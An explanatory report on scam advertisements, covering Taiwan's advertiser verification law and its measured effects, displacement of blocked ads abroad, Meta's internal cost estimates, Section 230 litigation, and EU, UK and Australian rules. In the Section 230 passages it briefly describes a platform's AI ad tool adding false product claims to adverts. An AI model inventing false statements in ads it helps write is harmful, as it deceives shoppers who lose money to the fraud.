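| September 2024 | The ministry opens a website where the public can report scams |
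| December 2024 | The ministry reports a fall in investment and impersonation scam ads |
| January 2025 | Verification becomes compulsory |
| June 2025 | Scans find fewer than 1,000 fake celebrity ads a week |
| June 2026 | Scans find about 670 impersonation ads a week |

AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025) shows that scam ads were already falling before verification became compulsory. Verification may still explain some of the early fall, because Meta began checking advertisers before the deadline. But the act also gave duties to banks, telecoms companies and online shops, according to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, and the ministry steadily sent platforms reported scams to remove. If verification removed 29% of scam ads and the other measures removed 94% of the rest, about 4% would remain, a total fall of 96%.

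The scans found 77,484 investment scam ads in the worst week of 2024 and an average of 388 a week in June 2026. Comparing these figures exaggerates the improvement, though not by much. If a typical week in 2024 had half as many ads as the worst week, the fall would still be 99%.

The scans may also miss new kinds of scam, which matters more. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, platforms build detection rules from the scams it reports, so scams that resemble earlier ones are the most likely to disappear. Fraudsters who change their wording could escape both the platforms and the scans. In June 2026 the scans were finding about 4,600 ads a month in the two categories. The public reporting website has led to more than 20,000 removal notices a month on average, although these also cover messages and other non-advertising content.

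In a 2026 survey in Taiwan by GASA, an international anti-scam group, and the caller-identification app Whoscall, 82% of respondents had encountered investment scams and 81% shopping scams. These could have arrived by phone or email, so the survey doesn't contradict the ministry's figures for adverts. But a fake boutique with invented owners fits neither of the ministry's two categories, so the 96% fall may not apply to fake shops. Meta's 29% figure is probably a better guide because it covers scam ads in general.

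Fraudsters can get past identity checks in several ways. Consultants hired by Meta found that Chinese advertisers used AI to forge documents and could easily buy other people's accounts. Even checking the advertising agency may not help much. In 2024, half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese agencies, worth $240 million a year in total, broke Meta's rules. Taiwan requires verification of both the advertiser and the person paying, with the aim of making it harder to hide behind a middleman.

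Verification also can't explain why Meta has so many more scam adverts than Google in Taiwan, because both have the same verification duty there. Police told the Taipei Times that Meta removed 26,074 scam adverts in the second quarter of 2025 and Google removed 418. Some of the gap may reflect how many adverts each company carries or how hard the police looked.

### Where the blocked adverts went

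Advertisers on Facebook can choose several countries for one campaign. Suppose a fake shop spends $1,000 a day on adverts, split equally between Taiwan and four other countries. If Taiwan's rule blocks the adverts there, Meta's system can spend the full $1,000 in the other four, raising the amount in each from $200 to $250. The fraudster would then cheat fewer people in Taiwan but more elsewhere.

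After Taiwan introduced its rule, revenue from blocked adverts was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", according to a March 2025 document seen by Reuters, which also said that the harm would move. Meta recovered much of the revenue it had lost in Taiwan.

Taiwan is too small for other countries to have noticed any rule-breaking adverts that moved abroad. A 29% cut in its $342 million of such adverts is worth about $99 million a year. If all of that moved abroad and spread evenly, it would add about 0.6% to the roughly $16 billion that Meta earned from rule-breaking adverts worldwide. The effect could be much larger in a few places, such as Hong Kong, if fraudsters mostly reused adverts written in Chinese.

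The increase in scam adverts elsewhere grows as more countries require verification. If countries with half of the world's scam adverts cut them by 29%, and all the blocked adverts moved, the remaining countries would see 29% more. Those countries would then have a stronger reason to require verification themselves. Briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg warned of this, though Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw them.

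Displacement also makes the rule look more effective than it is when researchers compare Taiwan with other countries. If scam ads fall by 29% in Taiwan and displacement raises them by 5% in a neighbouring country, the comparison would put the reduction in Taiwan at 32% instead of 29%.

A national rule can still protect the people who live under it. When Horwitz tried to advertise an obvious investment scam in November 2025, Meta's system required verification before the adverts could run in Taiwan or Singapore, but they ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. If any country targeted by an advert requires a check, Meta could reduce the displacement by withholding the advert everywhere until the advertiser passes.

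### What it would cost to verify everyone

Meta could introduce advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks, according to its documents. It estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that it might lose up to 4.8% of its revenue by blocking those who remained unverified, which would be up to $7.9 billion a year based on its 2024 revenue. The lost revenue therefore matters more to Meta than the cost of the checks. Some of that revenue would come from fraudsters, so Meta would lose money by blocking them even though everyone else would benefit.

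A vendor that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta that its checks would cost at least $20 each. At that price, the estimated $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably includes more than the vendor's fee. Meta says it turned the vendor down because the process took too long, not because of the price.

Meta's staff planned to announce in the first half of 2025 that the company would voluntarily verify all advertisers, but Meta postponed and then cancelled the announcement. Its documents describe a "reactive only" approach, in which Meta would verify all advertisers only where the law required it. A playbook advised staff to offer voluntary verification a year before they expected regulation, make it compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers after six months, and ask for more time if a law passed anyway. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

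Stone also argued that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. The Taiwanese results support this, since a 29% cut leaves most scam ads in place. But that would still be a large reduction from a single measure, and Meta's own staff described such checks as "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta's figure, 70% at the end of 2025, is a share of revenue, so the two can't be compared directly. If ten large companies supply 70% of a platform's revenue and 90 small shops supply the rest, the platform can reach 70% by verifying only 10% of its advertisers. A fake shop would most easily hide among the 90 that it hasn't checked.

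Google still blocked or removed over 8.3 billion adverts in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million accounts, according to figures it gave the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Many of these probably broke minor rules, but the figures suggest that identity checks don't replace other kinds of screening.

### Section 230 and paid adverts

In the United States, people who lose money to a scam ad usually can't sue the platform just for carrying it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information somebody else provided. The law makes no exception for information the platform was paid to show.

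The protection doesn't cover a platform's own content, which legally includes anything the platform helped to create or develop, even in part. Courts generally ask whether the platform contributed to what makes the content unlawful. A platform could correct the spelling in a fraudulent advert and stay protected, but it might lose the protection if it added the false claim.

Suppose a false boutique uploads a picture of a coat with the words "winter coat, $40". The platform's AI tool adds "hand-stitched from pure wool", and its delivery system picks people who are likely to buy. A shopper who receives thin polyester could make four kinds of claim:

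| The shopper's complaint | Who is responsible for it | Does Section 230 block the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The boutique used a misleading picture | The boutique | Usually |
| The platform chose to show the advert to this shopper | The platform's software | Courts disagree |
| The advert falsely described the coat as wool | The platform's tool, at least partly | Probably not |
| The platform had promised to keep scams out | The platform | Often not |

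Courts disagree about whether choosing an audience is part of publishing. Many have held that it is. But in a 2024 case about a dangerous challenge video, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech.

The claim about the wool is the newest. It resembles the one in the case Goldman described, where a court refused Meta immunity. Horwitz's test shows that an advert tool can invent false statements. But a victim would have to show that the tool wrote the false words and that they appeared in the published advert. The outcome is also unclear when the seller asks for the lie, for example by typing "say it's wool", because the platform could argue that its tool only followed instructions.

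Plaintiffs can also lose for reasons unrelated to Section 230. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment schemes that Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to advertise, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. The judge found that federal securities law barred the investors' state-law claims, which shouldn't be an obstacle for someone suing over a retail purchase, such as a coat.

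### Suits over scam ads

Claims based on a company's promises have had some success. The Ninth Circuit held in *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a case about scam ads on Facebook, that Section 230 blocked the users' negligence claim but not their claim that Meta had broken its terms of service. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, so its rulings affect many technology companies.

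In July 2026, Facebook users urged the court not to dismiss a suit over scam ads, arguing that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads", according to MediaPost's *Facebook Users To Court* (2026). Meta argued in a September filing that its terms don't commit it to the "impossible task" of protecting every user from misleading content, MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports. If courts accept this reading of the terms, users could lose even if Section 230 doesn't block their claims.

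In August 2026 the same court held that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than a right not to be sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The case concerned social media addiction, but the ruling could also help people suing over adverts. If a trial judge rejects a platform's Section 230 defence, the platform generally can't appeal until the case is over. It may have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial first, which gives it more reason to settle.

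In October, however, the court held that Section 230 protected Meta from a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken a contract by cancelling the site's account. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that the judges considered the cancellation a publisher's decision. Plaintiffs therefore cannot always avoid Section 230 by claiming breach of contract. The ruling should also reassure platforms that fear lawsuits from advertisers they ban.

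Governments and a consumer group have brought four suits against Meta since the Reuters reports:

- The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, alleging that Meta knowingly exposed its users to fraud and profited from it.
- The Consumer Federation of America sued in Washington, DC, in April 2026.
- Santa Clara County, in California, sued in May under the state's false advertising law.
- Rhode Island sued on 22 October under its consumer protection law.

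Rhode Island alleges that Meta told users it was keeping them safe while it knowingly exposed them to scams. Section 230 is less likely to block this claim because it concerns Meta's own statements. The state also alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers, and that a banned advertiser can return with just a new email address or phone number. Stanciuc reports that the state wants a penalty for each violation, refunds for consumers and the profits Meta made from the adverts. It also wants the court to order Meta to deal with scam adverts and to appoint a monitor.

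The order and the monitor could matter more than the money, because Meta couldn't comply just by changing what it tells users.

Meta strongly disagrees with the Virgin Islands' allegations. The Rhode Island and Santa Clara suits draw heavily on the Reuters documents, so they are not independent evidence of what Meta did. If these cases reach discovery, the plaintiffs could obtain documents that Reuters didn't see.

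### The European Union, Britain and Australia

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess serious risks and take reasonable steps to reduce them, but it doesn't make platforms pay for every scam ad. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken this requirement. The Commission suggested remedies including advertiser verification, easier ways to report large numbers of adverts, better training for reviewers, and sharing warnings with banks.

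If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion, far more than the $1 billion in penalties that Meta once expected from all regulators combined. The actual fine may be much lower. According to Xinhua's *Poland asks EU to fine Meta 250 mln euros over scam ads* (2026), Poland asked the Commission in August to fine Meta €250 million. That is about a fortieth of the maximum.

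Verification across the EU would protect far more people than Taiwan's rule, and fraudsters would find it harder to replace so many customers, although they could still target people in the rest of the world. The Associated Press reports that the European consumer group BEUC has called on the EU to investigate other large platforms too.

Payment law could also make platforms pay for fraud. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would let a bank recover a victim's refund from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. The rules still needed formal adoption and a transition period. In the earlier $40 coat example, the ad platform kept $20 from the sale even when the payment firm had to refund the buyer. If a rule like this covered the purchase, the platform would have to repay the $40 and would lose $20 overall, but only if somebody had already reported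 the shop.

In Britain, payment firms have had to refund most victims of bank-transfer fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost. A platform that carried the fraudulent advert pays nothing under this scheme. The Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest platforms to guard against fraudulent adverts, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, but that duty had not taken effect by the end of 2025.

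Australia passed its Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It can cover banks, phone companies and digital platforms, and lets victims claim compensation from any that fail in their duties. These duties apply to an industry only after the government designates it, so passing the law did not by itself require platforms to act.

### Whether small and foreign sellers would lose access

The main objection to platform liability is that it would drive out honest small sellers. A new shop with no sales history looks much like a fake one, and it brings the platform too little money to justify much checking. Shops in other countries are even harder to check.

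Suppose 100 new shops want to advertise, and each would bring the platform $100. Five are frauds, and each would cheat people out of $3,000. If the platform has to cover those losses, it earns $10,000 and pays out $15,000. It would do better to refuse all 100 shops, including the 95 honest ones.

Now suppose a $20 check catches four of the five frauds. The platform spends $2,000 on checks, earns $9,600 from the 96 shops that pass, and pays $3,000 for the fraud it missed. It keeps $4,600, so it has a reason to accept the honest shops. If the checks caught only two of the five, it would lose $1,200 by accepting the shops that passed, so it would turn everyone away. Liability is therefore much less of a threat to small sellers where platforms can verify them cheaply and accurately.

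Meta's own forecast suggests that most unverified advertisers, measured by spending, would accept verification. In 2024, 45% of its advertising revenue came from unverified advertisers, and it expected to lose at most 4.8% of its total revenue by requiring verification. It therefore expected to keep at least 89% of the revenue from unverified advertisers. A large number of very small advertisers could still leave without much effect on revenue.

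An honest foreign seller can meet Taiwan's requirements fairly easily. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' standard, *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, lets people send a passport or an equivalent government document from abroad. The platform can then confirm their identity by matching a bank account, sending a one-time password or making a video call. A company can use its registration certificate.

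Part of the act does support the objection, because a platform that complies with it doesn't have to compensate a user whose account it wrongly suspends. This encourages platforms to act quickly on reports, but it also makes mistakes cheaper for them. A small shop that loses its account just before Christmas may have no way to recover its losses. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help.

Small platforms could suffer as well as small sellers. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the August ruling exposes services of every size to long and expensive lawsuits. Legislators can limit this by exempting small companies, as Taiwan did when it applied its advertising rules to only four companies. The United States already has a size threshold for sellers, requiring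 online marketplaces to verify those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue in a year.

Verifying advertisers gives victims and regulators somebody to pursue, and makes it harder for a banned seller to return. It doesn't show whether a coat is wool, and a false boutique that sends poor clothes may have a genuine company registration. If platforms also have to show where the advertiser is, shoppers can use that information before they pay. Heather Harris might not have spent £120 on blouses from Sylvia and Grace if the advert had named a company in China. Honest Chinese clothing companies would probably lose some customers too, because some shoppers would distrust them just for being foreign.
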